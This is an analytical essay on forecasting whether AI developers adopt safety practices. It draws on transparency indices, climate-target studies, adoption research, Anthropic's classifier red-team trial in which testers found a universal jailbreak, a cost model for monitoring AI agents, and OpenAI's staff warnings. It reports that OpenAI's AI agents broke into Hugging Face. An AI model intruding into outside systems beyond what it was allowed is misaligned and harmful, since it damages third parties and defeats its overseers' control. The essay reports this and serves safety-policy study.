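A company's record loses value as its leaders, products and competitors change. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. Six companies appeared in all three editions of the index, and their order almost reversed in two years:

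| Company | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 |

Ranking these companies in 2025 by their 2023 scores would have been less accurate than ranking them at random. Part of the change comes from the index itself, since only nine indicators stayed exactly the same and many of the others became stricter. The new indicators cannot explain all of it, because they applied to all six companies, and some companies plainly disclosed less than before. In 2024 OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it did not. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

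Formal policies also change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally from the third version of its scaling policy. But a change in a public commitment may not reflect a change in what staff do.

The evidence behind the White House scores is now almost two years old. A forecaster can allow for that by halving a record's weight for each year of age. OpenAI's 30 indicators then count as 7.5, and shrinking toward the average brings its rate down to 68%, compared with 77% for a fresh record. The yearly halving is a judgment call, and a forecaster might discount more steeply for a company that has since replaced its safety leadership or gone public.

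### Corporate climate targets

The AI record is short and covers few companies, so a comparison with corporate climate targets can help. Like most AI commitments, these targets are public promises to reduce harm to outsiders, usually without a penalty for failure. The deadlines for many of the climate targets have already passed.

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) examined 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions ended in 2020. It included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought. 633 companies (61%) met their targets and 88 (8%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) dropped their targets from their reporting without ever disclosing the outcome. Finnair, for example, left its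 2020 target out of that year's financial statements and set two new ones, for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Companies that missed their targets usually stopped reporting on them. Jiang and colleagues used emissions data to work out what had happened to the missing targets that set an absolute limit on emissions. About 63% of the companies with these targets would have missed them. If the same share applies to all 320 companies that went silent, roughly 72% of the 1,041 companies reached their targets, but only 37% of the silent ones did. Silence was therefore much stronger evidence of failure here than in the invented example of the previous section. The pandemic doesn't explain the disappearances, since only 15% of the silent companies stopped reporting their targets in 2020.

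When companies missed a target, the researchers found no significant reaction in share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings, and the media covered only three of the 88 acknowledged or recorded failures. Announcing a target, by contrast, had improved both media sentiment and ratings. In 2025, 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target (Tonello, 2026, *Emission Impossible*), but a forecaster who used that figure as the rate at which companies meet their targets would be far too optimistic.

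The study only partly supports the idea that companies keep easier promises more often. More ambitious targets were no more likely to fail. But companies in high-emission industries, where cuts tend to be harder, met their targets less often, mostly because more of their targets disappeared. Companies that received more media coverage on emissions did better, which may be mildly encouraging for AI, since the largest developers are constantly in the news.

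Climate targets are more precise than most AI commitments. Emissions cuts can be checked against a stated percentage, but a promise to "empower" a safety team has no exact threshold. The companies also chose their own targets and volunteered their data to the organization that collected it, so they were probably more willing than average to meet them. Both differences suggest that 61% is somewhat high for AI. For a voluntary promise by a developer with no useful record of its own, a starting probability between 50% and 60% is reasonable if the question requires public evidence. If the deadline passes and the developer says nothing, the chance that it kept the promise is probably below half.

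## Weighing what the practice costs and how it fits existing work

Past records give a starting probability for a kind of practice, but two measures with the same purpose can require very different things of a company. For example, a developer can block dangerous requests by running separate AI models that check every question and answer, or by first taking a quick reading of signals that the main model already produces. Anthropic has built both. According to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first system added 23.7% to computing costs and the second adds about 1%. A forecaster who treated them as the same practice would miss the main reason a company might reject one and accept the other.

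### Rogers's five attributes

*Innovation attributes and managers' decisions about the adoption of innovations in organizations* (Vagnani and Volpe, 2017) quotes Rogers's definitions of the five attributes, most of which concern how potential adopters perceive the innovation. The developer's opinion of a safety practice therefore matters more for predicting adoption than an outsider's.

Relative advantage is the degree to which something new seems better than what it replaces. A safety practice can have this advantage by letting a developer do something it otherwise couldn't. Anthropic's policy allows the company to release more capable models only if safeguards keep the risks acceptable. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic hoped that classifiers that detect and block harmful content would help it meet that condition for models that could assist with weapons of mass destruction.

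Compatibility is how well a practice fits a company's existing values, experience and needs. Anthropic's later system fits well technically because it uses a probe, a small detector that uses the results of calculations the model has already made. Protecting model weights was a poor fit for Meta, which released the weights of its main models.

Complexity is how hard the innovation is to understand and use. A safety case under OpenAI's guidelines is complex because several groups of staff have to write, challenge and review it. Paying outsiders who report flaws is much simpler, and software companies have done it for years.

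Trialability means that people can try an innovation on a limited scale. Anthropic ran such a trial in February 2025, before it put the classifiers into its products. For one week it invited the public to try to make a single protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least the first question together spent about 3,700 hours on the task. Four got past all eight, and one found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that defeats the safeguards on every question.

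Observability is how visible the results are to others. Prevented harm is hard to see, but simulated attacks can show a safeguard's effect. When Anthropic sent 10,000 machine-written attacks to a model, 86% succeeded without protective classifiers and 4.4% with them. A similar figure would be much harder to produce for a program that watches for employees who might steal model weights.

### How well the attributes predict adoption

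In a meta-analysis of 75 articles on the features of innovations, Tornatzky and Klein (1982) found that compatibility, relative advantage and complexity had the most consistent significant relationships with adoption. The evidence for trialability and observability was less consistent.

Vagnani and Volpe reached a similar result with 165 later studies of organizations. They measured how strongly each attribute was correlated with adoption, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no relationship. The correlation was 0.39 for relative advantage, 0.36 for compatibility, −0.33 for complexity, 0.30 for observability and 0.11 for trialability. These correlations are modest. Squaring them shows that relative advantage is associated with about 15% of the variation in adoption, and trialability with about 1%. A company's agreement to a small pilot is therefore weak evidence that it will adopt the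 practice.

The findings on cost are mixed. *Innovation adoption attributes* (Kapoor, Dwivedi and Williams, 2014) reports that Tornatzky and Klein found no significant relationship between cost and adoption. It did find one in later research, but only a handful of studies gave usable statistics. Cost may predict adoption poorly in ordinary business because an expensive machine often earns back its price. A safety practice that mainly protects people outside the company earns back less, so its cost probably matters more.

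Most of these studies asked about an innovation after the organization had decided on it, which is a serious weakness for forecasting. *Rogers' Innovation Adoption Attributes* (2014), a separate review by Kapoor and colleagues, found that 78% of studies of relative advantage did this. Managers who have already bought a system have reason to call it useful, so the correlations are probably higher than a forecaster could achieve in advance. The companies were also small, with a median of 100 employees in Vagnani and Volpe's sample, and most of the studies concerned technologies such as online sales systems.

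A forecaster can avoid the hindsight problem by scoring a practice on the five attributes before the company decides, ideally with help from people who work there. *A diffusion of innovations measurement scale* (Overbye-Thompson and Hamilton, 2025) provides a questionnaire for this, tested on samples totaling 2,019 people.

### Seventy-three trials in American cities

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines which of a complete set of experiments led to adoption. Between 2015 and 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioral science to public policy, helped 67 departments in 30 US cities run 73 randomized trials. In a typical trial, the city sent a new or reworded message to a random group of residents and compared their behavior with that of other residents. One trial tested whether a simpler letter would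 persuade more people to pay overdue traffic fines. On average, the messages raised the response rate from about 15% to 17%.

Conditions for adoption were unusually good. City staff had helped design the messages, the legal and political obstacles were already resolved, and a letter or email costs little. The researchers contacted every department from March 2021 onward and learned the outcome of all 73 trials. They counted a change as adopted if the department had used at least one of the tested versions after the trial. Departments adopted changes from only 20 of the 73 trials (27%).

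Before releasing the results, the researchers asked 118 people to predict them. More than half of these forecasters were academic researchers, and others worked in government or in units that run such trials. DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) set the predictions beside the results in a short summary of the study:

| Type of trial | Trials | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
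| All trials | 73 | 32% | 27% |
| No effect or a negative effect | 16 | 11% | 25% |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 24 | 23% | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 33 | 47% | 30% |
| New communication | 52 | 30% | 12% |
| Change to an existing communication | 21 | 41% | 67% |

The forecasters were nearly right about the overall adoption rate but wrong about what influences it. They expected cities to adopt a clearly successful change about four times as often as one that did nothing or backfired. The actual rates were 30% and 25%, a gap that chance could easily explain. They also expected adoption rates for existing and new communications to differ by only 11 percentage points, but the actual difference was 55. Government employees came somewhat closer but still predicted only 22 points.

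The best single predictor of adoption was whether the communication already existed. Given one trial that led to adoption and one that did not, this predictor alone picks out the adopted one 78% of the time, counting a tie as half a correct answer. Strength of evidence alone does so 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Combining strength of evidence with features of the city and the style of the message raises the figure to only 72%.

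Evidence did seem to matter once a routine was in place. Among existing communications, adoption was 90% for those that had produced a significant improvement and 45% for those that had not. Among new communications, the published figures imply that cities adopted only one of the 23 that had produced a significant improvement and five of the 29 that had not. These groups are small, but a good result was clearly not enough to get cities to adopt communications that nobody had the job of sending.

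DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the pattern to organizational inertia. A department that already mails a yearly tax notice has staff and a schedule for it, so it only has to change the wording. A department that sent its first notice for the experiment has to decide to send another. All the departments that failed to adopt a new communication sent nothing afterward. The cost of paper and postage doesn't explain the pattern, because the gap was almost the same for emails and other online messages. Differences in how well cities are run don't explain it either, since the gap also appeared between trials within the same city.

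### City letters and AI developers

A forecaster can apply this finding to AI by asking whether the company already does something that the practice would modify. A developer that tests every model before release can add a test for another danger with little reorganization. A first outside audit requires a contract, access rules, and staff to answer the auditor's questions. Even if the audit goes well, the company may not repeat it unless someone has the job of arranging the next one.

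AI developers differ from city departments in ways that could raise or lower adoption. They have more money and technical staff, and each new model is an occasion to change their procedures. On average, the 118 forecasters expected companies to act on evidence more often than cities do. But safety practices can cost far more than a letter, and they usually bring a company less direct benefit than extra fines bring a city.

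There is little evidence from other companies. DellaVigna and colleagues know of no comprehensive data on what companies do after their own experiments, though they suspect that inertia is a problem there too. Adoption varied widely in the few studies they list. A US car rental company adopted a new pricing method at none of ten sites, and 14% of soccer-ball makers in Pakistan took up a more efficient production method. Indian textile plants were using 46% of the management practices that consultants had introduced nine years earlier. All of these changes were supposed to make money, so companies can be slow to adopt even measures that serve their own interests.

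Like the cities, AI developers are probably more likely to adopt a practice that modifies an existing routine, but the size of the effect may differ. In the cities, the odds of adoption were about 15 times higher for existing communications than for new ones. With so few trials, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 83% for existing communications and from 5% to 23% for new ones. A cautious forecaster might use a factor of four for AI, doubling the odds when a practice modifies a routine and halving them when it needs a new one. A starting probability of 50% then becomes 67% or 33%. This adjustment is a judgment call, and it double-counts the need for a new routine if the starting probability already comes from practices that needed one.

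### When developers buy the most safety for the cost

Cost could not explain much in the cities because every change was cheap. Safety practices range from needing almost no resources to using a large share of a developer's computing power. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2026) describes when cost should and should not predict a developer's choices.

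In this model, a developer's safety budget is the most usefulness it will give up to gain safety. People who want more safety can try to enlarge the budget or invent techniques that provide more safety within the same budget. One assumption is that the developer picks the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness given up.

Shlegeris thinks this assumption holds in two situations. In the first, a "rushed reasonable developer" agrees with the safety advocate about the risks but is under pressure, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. In the second, a company negotiates directly with people who understand the technology. For example, valuable employees might threaten to quit, and the company might agree to changes up to a certain total cost. If the employees choose the changes, they will pick those they believe do the most good, and they can see whether the company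 carries them out.

The assumption fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then tries to satisfy them, and the measure that does so may not be the one that reduces risk most. Shlegeris suggests rating measures by political feasibility in such cases. Cost still counts, but it may matter less than how easily outsiders understand the request (legibility), whether they can check that the company complied (verifiability) and which groups happen to like the idea.

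An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse a forecast. Suppose a developer will use 5% of its computing power for safety. Monitoring its AI agents would take 4% and remove 20% of the risk, a classifier would take 1% and remove 10%, and an outside review would take 3% and remove 6%. A developer seeking the most safety would choose monitoring and the classifier, which together remove 30% of the risk. If a regulator insists on the review because it is the only measure the regulator can check, the developer has 2% left, which is enough for the classifier but not for monitoring. The total reduction falls to 16%. The developer is now unlikely to adopt monitoring, even though monitoring would take the same computing power and remove the same share of the risk as before.

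A law that limited the total risk a company may create would avoid this problem by letting the company choose its own measures. Shlegeris thinks such a law is unlikely to work, because companies will probably create so much risk that a government that recognized it would do something far more drastic than set a limit. If a company officially stayed under the limit, its risk assessment would therefore probably be inaccurate. Laws that require particular measures also have problems, because legislators have to choose the measures in advance and companies can lobby to change them.

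The 2023 White House scores fit the idea that visible measures do better, since companies scored best on watermarking and worst on securing model weights. The scores are weak evidence, though, because they were based only on what companies had disclosed. The 2026 pledge to hire auditors is a somewhat better example, because officials and journalists can easily understand it and check whether a company has signed a contract.

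A forecaster should find out who is asking for the measure and how they would know if the company ignored it. If the company's own safety researchers want it, the best guide to adoption is how much risk they think it removes for its cost. If a government or the public wants it, the company may choose a more expensive measure that produces a public document over a cheaper one that outsiders can't see.

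### Proposals that companies find too costly

According to Shlegeris, staff at AI companies often complain that safety researchers suggest impractical measures. Some safety researchers agree, and think their field spends too much effort on plans, such as high-assurance safety cases, that only a company willing to accept great sacrifice and inconvenience would follow.

Such a bias could arise in two ways. Employees would make their company look reckless if they admitted how little delay it would tolerate, so outsiders may overestimate its tolerance. Advocates outside the companies may also avoid discussing undemanding measures, because they fear making low standards seem acceptable or hope to bargain down from a large demand. If so, the number of papers about a practice is weak evidence of whether companies will adopt it.

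The complaint doesn't mean that researchers should work only on measures that require little sacrifice from companies. Shlegeris still expects that a few people inside companies could reduce the risk considerably with such measures, but now favors pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. Thinking from a company's point of view made Shlegeris's proposals more practical, but it may also have drawn too much attention to what people with little influence can achieve. Companies sometimes make large sacrifices, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training in 2026. Techniques that are expensive to run can also become cheap, as Anthropic's classifiers did.

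### Estimating the cost

Four effects of most practices are worth estimating: the computing power they use, the staff time they take, the delay they cause, and the customers they turn away or annoy. Anthropic reported that its first classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and led the model to refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations the company checked. An increase that small could have been due to chance. An earlier prototype was worse on both counts, and Anthropic acknowledged that the prototype might not have been practical to use.

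The computing required rose before it fell. Anthropic first replaced its separate checks on questions and answers with one classifier that reads both together. This cut successful attacks by more than half but required 50% more computing. The company then put the probe in front to screen every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones to a more powerful check that needs more computing. This brought the extra computing down to roughly 1%, and in a month of real use the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

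The rest of the calculation needs invented numbers. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on computing to serve a model that receives 10 billion harmless requests. Each wrongly refused request costs 50 cents in lost business, on average. Twenty people work on the classifiers at $1 million each, including overheads. Preparing the system delays one release by two weeks, and each week of delay costs $10 million in profit. The costs for the year are then:

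| Cost | First system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | $237 million | $10 million |
| Refused customers | $19 million | $2.5 million |
| Staff time | $20 million | $20 million |
| Delay | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total | $296 million | $52.5 million |

Computing makes up 80% of the total cost for the first system but only 19% for the later one. A forecaster who looked only at the published overhead would think the total cost had fallen by 96%, when it fell by 82%. Once a safeguard uses little computing power, the main obstacles become staff time and delay, and companies rarely publish figures for either.

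The cost of each refusal is the least certain input, but the estimate would have to be far off to change the result for the first system. Refusals would cost more than computing only if each one lost the company more than $6. For the later system the threshold is $2, which is conceivable if the refused customers are businesses with large accounts.

The first system would be even more costly for a developer that has no spare chips. If each request takes 23.7% more computing, the same chips can handle about 19% fewer requests, and the developer loses that revenue. An overhead of 1% would reduce capacity by about 1%. A forecaster should therefore find out whether a company is short of computing power before judging how much an overhead matters. OpenAI accepted an overhead of roughly 20% for monitoring, so an overhead close to that of Anthropic's first system does not rule out adoption.

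Anthropic also reports that the later system is harder to break. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. That may be too little testing to show an improvement, because the public trial of the first version lasted more than twice as many hours and participants found a universal jailbreak only near the end. If the improvement is real, the company got more safety for less money, so a developer with a small safety budget could now afford the practice.

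A forecast should use the cost a company will face at the deadline, which may be much lower than today's. The computing overhead of these classifiers fell by more than 90% between two announcements about a year apart. Forecasters should not assume the same decline elsewhere, because this is a single success and researchers have less reason to publicize safeguards that stayed expensive. A similar decline is more likely when a technique does the same heavy computation on every request, because a quick first check can then avoid most of it. A training pause cannot be shortened this way, because the delay is the practice itself.

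## Finding out who inside the company must agree

The person who runs the training schedule can block a safeguard even if it adds only 1% to computing costs. The burdens of a practice fall on particular people. The computing power it uses comes out of some team's allocation, and a delay hurts whoever promised a release date. A forecaster therefore needs a list of the people who could block the practice, as well as an estimate of its total burden.

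### The roles in a buying center

The term "buying center" comes from a 1967 book by the marketing researchers Patrick Robinson, Charles Faris and Yoram Wind. In 1972 Frederick Webster and Wind described five roles within it:

- Users work with the product once the company has it.
- Influencers supply information or set requirements that the product must meet.
- Deciders have the authority to choose.
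- Buyers deal with the supplier and arrange the terms.
- Gatekeepers control what information reaches the others and who gets to speak to them.

Later writers added the initiator, who first proposes the purchase. One person can hold several roles, and several people can share one.

Kemmerling and Herbst, in *A Status Quo of Buying Center Analysis*, sorted 127 papers from 1970 to 2012 and found that studies of these people's influence were the most common. But influence is hard to measure. Johnston and Bonoma (1981), in *The Buying Center*, note that participants in earlier studies largely agreed on who had taken part in a purchase but not on who had mattered most, and that every group rated itself among the most important. Asking company staff who took part in the last similar decision will therefore give a forecaster more reliable answers than asking who has the power.

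The people who must agree may change from one decision to the next. Naumann, Lincoln and McWilliams (1984), in *The purchase of components*, found that each department's perceived influence varied with the kind of purchase and its phase. Legal staff, for instance, might have no opinion on whether outside testing is a good idea but later delay the contract for months.

### First-time and repeat decisions

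Robinson, Faris and Wind also distinguished first-time purchases, modified repeats and routine repeats. Johnston and Bonoma tested whether this and other features of a purchase change who takes part. They studied 62 purchases at 31 companies, ranging from a first boring mill to the renewal of a typewriter maintenance contract. In each company they interviewed one person involved in the purchase, then the people that person had dealt with, and so on, for a total of 241 interviews.

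First-time purchases involved more departments than repeat purchases, but not significantly more people. Purchases that participants considered important involved more people, departments and levels of management. Purchases that took longer also involved more people and levels, perhaps because each extra person adds time. Company size made no significant difference, which counts against Sheth's suggestion that large companies are more likely to decide jointly. The purchasing manager's role ranged from none to contact with everyone involved, and nothing the researchers measured predicted it, so a job title is a poor guide to who takes part.

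The sample is seriously limited for forecasting because the companies had completed all 62 purchases. Johnston and Bonoma could show who takes part when a company goes ahead, but not whether having more participants makes a refusal more likely.

For an AI developer, a first outside audit resembles a first-time purchase, adding a test for another danger resembles a modified repeat purchase, and running the same test on the next model resembles a routine one. This distinction may help explain why American cities adopted changes to existing letters so much more often than new letters, since a new letter may need help from departments that have never worked on one together. A forecaster who counts those extra departments should not also apply the full adjustment for new routines from the previous section, because that would partly count the same obstacle twice.

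### The same roles in an AI developer

| Role | Who is likely to hold it | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | A safety researcher or an outside group such as METR | Whether anyone proposes the practice |
| User | Training and product teams | Whether staff follow it in daily work |
| Influencer | Safety researchers, security and legal staff | The evidence and the requirements |
| Gatekeeper | Security and legal staff | Outsiders' access to models and records |
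| Buyer | Whoever signs contracts or allocates computing power | Money and chips |
| Decider | The chief executive or another senior leader, sometimes with the board's safety committee | Final approval |

The person who decides may not be the most senior one. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, OpenAI employees told *The New York Times* that its president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. If so, a promise from Altman about security would have been weaker evidence of adoption than one from Brockman or Stuckey. The OpenAI board's safety committee oversees decisions that executives have already made, so most practices don't need its separate approval.

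A developer adopting a safety practice is usually not buying anything. Outside audits and tests do involve a supplier and a contract, but a company's own staff build most monitoring systems and write its safety cases. Adoption is harder than an ordinary purchase for three reasons. A product has a salesperson who is paid to keep the proposal moving, while a practice built in-house may have only a researcher with other work to do. A purchase is mostly over once the company signs, but a practice that uses computing power needs fresh approval at every budget review. And some practices take power away from the people who approve them, as when a chief executive lets the head of safety block a release. The buying center is still a useful checklist of people to ask about, but research on it can't supply the probabilities for a forecast.

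### The arithmetic of several approvals

Small doubts about whether each person will agree can add up to a large doubt about whether a practice will be approved. Suppose it needs approval from a training team, the security team, legal staff, whoever allocates computing power, and the chief executive. If each has a 90% chance of agreeing and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five agree is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A sponsor who resolves most of their doubts, raising each chance to 97%, raises the total to 86%.

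The five people's decisions are probably correlated, because they see the same evidence, worry about the same competitors and know what the chief executive wants. The chance of approval would be 90% if they always agreed or refused together, and 50% if no two of them ever refused the same proposal.

A more realistic case lies between these extremes. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the company's leaders are in a mood to accept safety measures. Each person has a 98% chance of agreeing if they are, and a 66% chance if they aren't. Each person's overall chance is still 90%, but the chance that all five agree is now about 71%, because refusals tend to occur together. Johnston and Bonoma's results suggest that independence is a better assumption in companies that put more of their communication about a purchase in writing, because in those companies forms passed from one person to the next and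 the participants had fewer direct contacts with each other.

A forecaster can avoid treating the approvals as independent by estimating each one in order, assuming the earlier people said yes. The list of approvers should include only people who can block the practice. A refusal may lead to a weaker version that everyone accepts, so the forecaster should check whether that version would still meet the minimum content in the resolution criteria.

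The number of people who must agree also affects whether a company follows a rule after adopting it. Under OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases, any one of several senior reviewers can veto a training run. If five reviewers each had an independent 10% chance of objecting, the chance of a veto would be 41%. If all five had to object to stop the run, the chance would be 0.001%.

### Research on executive support

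*Adoption Process of IT Innovations in Organizations* lists 40 studies that examined whether support from top management helps an organization adopt new technology. It also lists 16 that examined the role of a product champion, an enthusiast at any level of the organization who promotes the innovation.

The benefit of management support seems to depend on how many people have to change their work together. *A Contingent Model for the Role of Management Support in IS Implementation* (Sharma and Yetton, 1997) reports a preliminary analysis of 21 studies. The average correlation between management support and success was 0.19 for systems that people can use fairly independently, such as software that helps a manager make decisions. It was 0.36 for systems that tie many people's tasks together, such as those that plan a factory's materials. If half of all projects had strong support and half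 succeeded, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that 68% of the supported projects succeeded, compared with 32% of the others. A correlation of 0.19 would mean about 60% and 40%.

Sharma and Yetton concluded in *The Contingent Effects of Management Support and Task Interdependence* (2001) that management support helps only to the extent that people's tasks depend on each other. Hwang and Schmidt objected that this pattern disappears under a statistical model that allows the true effect to differ from study to study. Sharma and Yetton defended their finding in *Top management support and IS implementation* (2011). If they are right, a management sponsor matters more for monitoring a training run, which needs the training, security and infrastructure teams to cooperate, than for a tool that one safety team can run alone.

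*Assessing the Connections Among Top Management Support, IT Assimilation, and Business Value* (Jeyaraj, Roberts and Gerow, 2023) also found that top management support goes with greater uptake of IT. But explicit support was not linked to more uptake than implicit support, so a chief executive's public endorsement may add little to quiet backing.

As with Rogers's attributes, hindsight probably inflates these correlations, because researchers often ask about support after the project has succeeded or failed. Executives can also start backing a project because it is going well. In a meta-analysis of 104 studies of teams, Hulsheger et al. (2009) found that support for innovation correlated with innovation itself at between 0.4 and 0.5, but the results differed substantially depending on whether teams rated their own innovation or someone else did. However, a later reanalysis of research on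 management support still found a substantial effect after allowing for the bias that arises when the same people rate both support and success.

The increase from 59% to 86% in the example multiplies the odds of adoption by about 4.2. The higher correlation, 0.36, implies a similar ratio of about 4.5 between projects with and without strong support. The example is therefore plausible only if that correlation is accurate and hindsight has not inflated it. Sharma and Yetton also measured the success of systems that organizations had already chosen, which is closer to following a practice than to deciding to adopt one. A cautious forecaster might use the lower correlation, raising a 50% estimate to about 60% for a practice with a confirmed sponsor and lowering it to about 40% for one without.

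### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI's 2023 promise to its Superalignment team shows how a practice with prominent sponsors can still fail. OpenAI promised the team, led by cofounder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and longtime researcher Jan Leike, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". But the team still had to get its chips through the ordinary quarterly budget, though it could ask for extra capacity between budgets. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team when leaders refused these extra requests, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. In buying-center terms, Sutskever and Leike were initiators and users of a resource that other executives controlled.

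Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman came back. Kahn's sources said the team had lost the only member with enough political capital to argue for its computing power, and five of them said its shortage of computing power then got worse. This fits the idea that a practice depends on its sponsor. One source disagreed and said the team had struggled to get computing power from the beginning. If that is right, even a cofounder in good standing could not get OpenAI to deliver what it had publicly promised.

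The promise also had no agreed measure. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* later reported that the team received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If both sets of percentages refer to the same total, OpenAI could have claimed to be on schedule under the third interpretation until it dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after the promise.

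OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI described this as making them part of its wider research arm. Such a move could bring safety researchers closer to the teams whose work they want to change, but it also left nobody with the specific job of claiming the 20%.

### Staff warnings at OpenAI

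*The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that two OpenAI employees, acting without a sponsor, had emailed top executives to warn that no one was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. They did so months before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company takes every security report and concern seriously, 杨 reports.

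Other employees had raised broader security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had taken these concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) also reports that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, took charge of securing the company's internal systems and in August 2026 reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to that work. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security program is working.

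The contrast suggests that one executive with staff to assign achieved more than years of warnings. But Sottiaux reassigned the engineers the month after the Hugging Face break-in, and the break-in may have persuaded OpenAI to act whoever was in charge. Journalists look for ignored warnings after something goes wrong. They are less likely to hear about warnings that executives acted on, or ignored warnings that turned out not to matter, so their reports don't establish how often staff concerns lead to change.

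Employees can also spread an idea without gaining job security. Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, coined the word "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety can catch up, according to a letter by Wang and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 that used the word, and OpenAI put it in the title of its August post about pausing some training. OpenAI fired Wang, Balesni and Korbak around the start of October.

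NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three said OpenAI had punished them for speaking openly about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, and denied that it fires people for raising concerns. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the break-in. Kemmerling and Herbst describe a similar role in the buying center, held by someone who manages contacts within the group and with outsiders. Wind and Thomas Robertson added this role in 1982. Whatever the reason for the firings, a forecaster estimating whether OpenAI will keep using outside evaluators should find out who took over Korbak's work.

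The open letter also shows why the number of concerned employees is a weak signal of whether a company will adopt a safety practice. Many people at these companies already want more caution, and in November staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were still accusing management of putting the race ahead of safety, according to NV's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026).

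### Ten concerned employees

Buck Shlegeris has considered what a small group could achieve with no sponsor. In his scenario, ten people at an AI company are seriously worried about AI systems pursuing goals of their own, while the company only claims to be. Staff can start projects without much permission, but the ten have little political capital, and they keep their jobs mainly because leaving them alone is easier than firing them. They could gather evidence of the risk, research how to make models trustworthy, or put safeguards in place. Any safeguard would have to use few resources and require almost nothing of their colleagues.

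The sharpest critic, drawing partly on experience at Google, replied that almost nothing useful meets the second condition. A new safeguard can break a system that works, and the people who maintain that system have other things to do. Even getting the necessary information means interrupting someone. The critic conceded that the group might be able to monitor the company's own use of its models if the checks ran after the fact and didn't delay anyone's work, especially if they also produced analyses the company wanted.

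The participants also disagreed about computing power. Shlegeris thought ten people, 1% of a staff of a thousand researchers, might get 3% of the computing power. The critic expected about 0.3%, since the company would see their work as less useful than other research. Another participant said 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team. If the promise meant 5% of its July 2023 computing power each year, 3% of the company's total would exceed it once that total had grown by more than two-thirds.

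The Superalignment team's experience supports the lower estimate. It had about 25 members, a cofounder as its leader and a public promise, and it reportedly received 1% to 2%. Ten people without any of those advantages should expect less. For a company like the one in the scenario, a forecaster could reasonably give after-the-fact monitoring a fair chance of adoption and anything that delays a training run almost none. The scenario fits some developers better than others. One participant argued that it does not describe Anthropic, because many employees there would try to put reasonable safeguards in place.

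### Public signs of a real sponsor

Outsiders can rarely see who argues for a practice in meetings, but they can look for a named owner, a budget, and power to delay a release. Three efforts at OpenAI compare as follows:

| Sign | 2023 computing pledge | 2026 security work | 2026 safety-case guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Sutskever and Leike | Sottiaux | Senior reviewers, including the head of safety |
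| Budget | 20% promised, with no agreed way to count it | A quarter of production engineers, according to one source | Not known |
| Power to delay | Not known | Not known | Any senior reviewer can veto a training run |

A named owner is the easiest sign to find that a company will adopt a practice, but also the weakest, as the 2023 pledge shows. The owner should have authority over the teams that must change their work. Sottiaux could reassign engineers, while Leike had to ask other executives for chips.

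A budget is stronger evidence if the company states the amount, the period and how it will be counted, and if whoever is responsible for the practice controls it. If other executives review the budget every quarter, they can eliminate it without announcing it. Staff the company has already reassigned are better evidence than a percentage it plans to provide.

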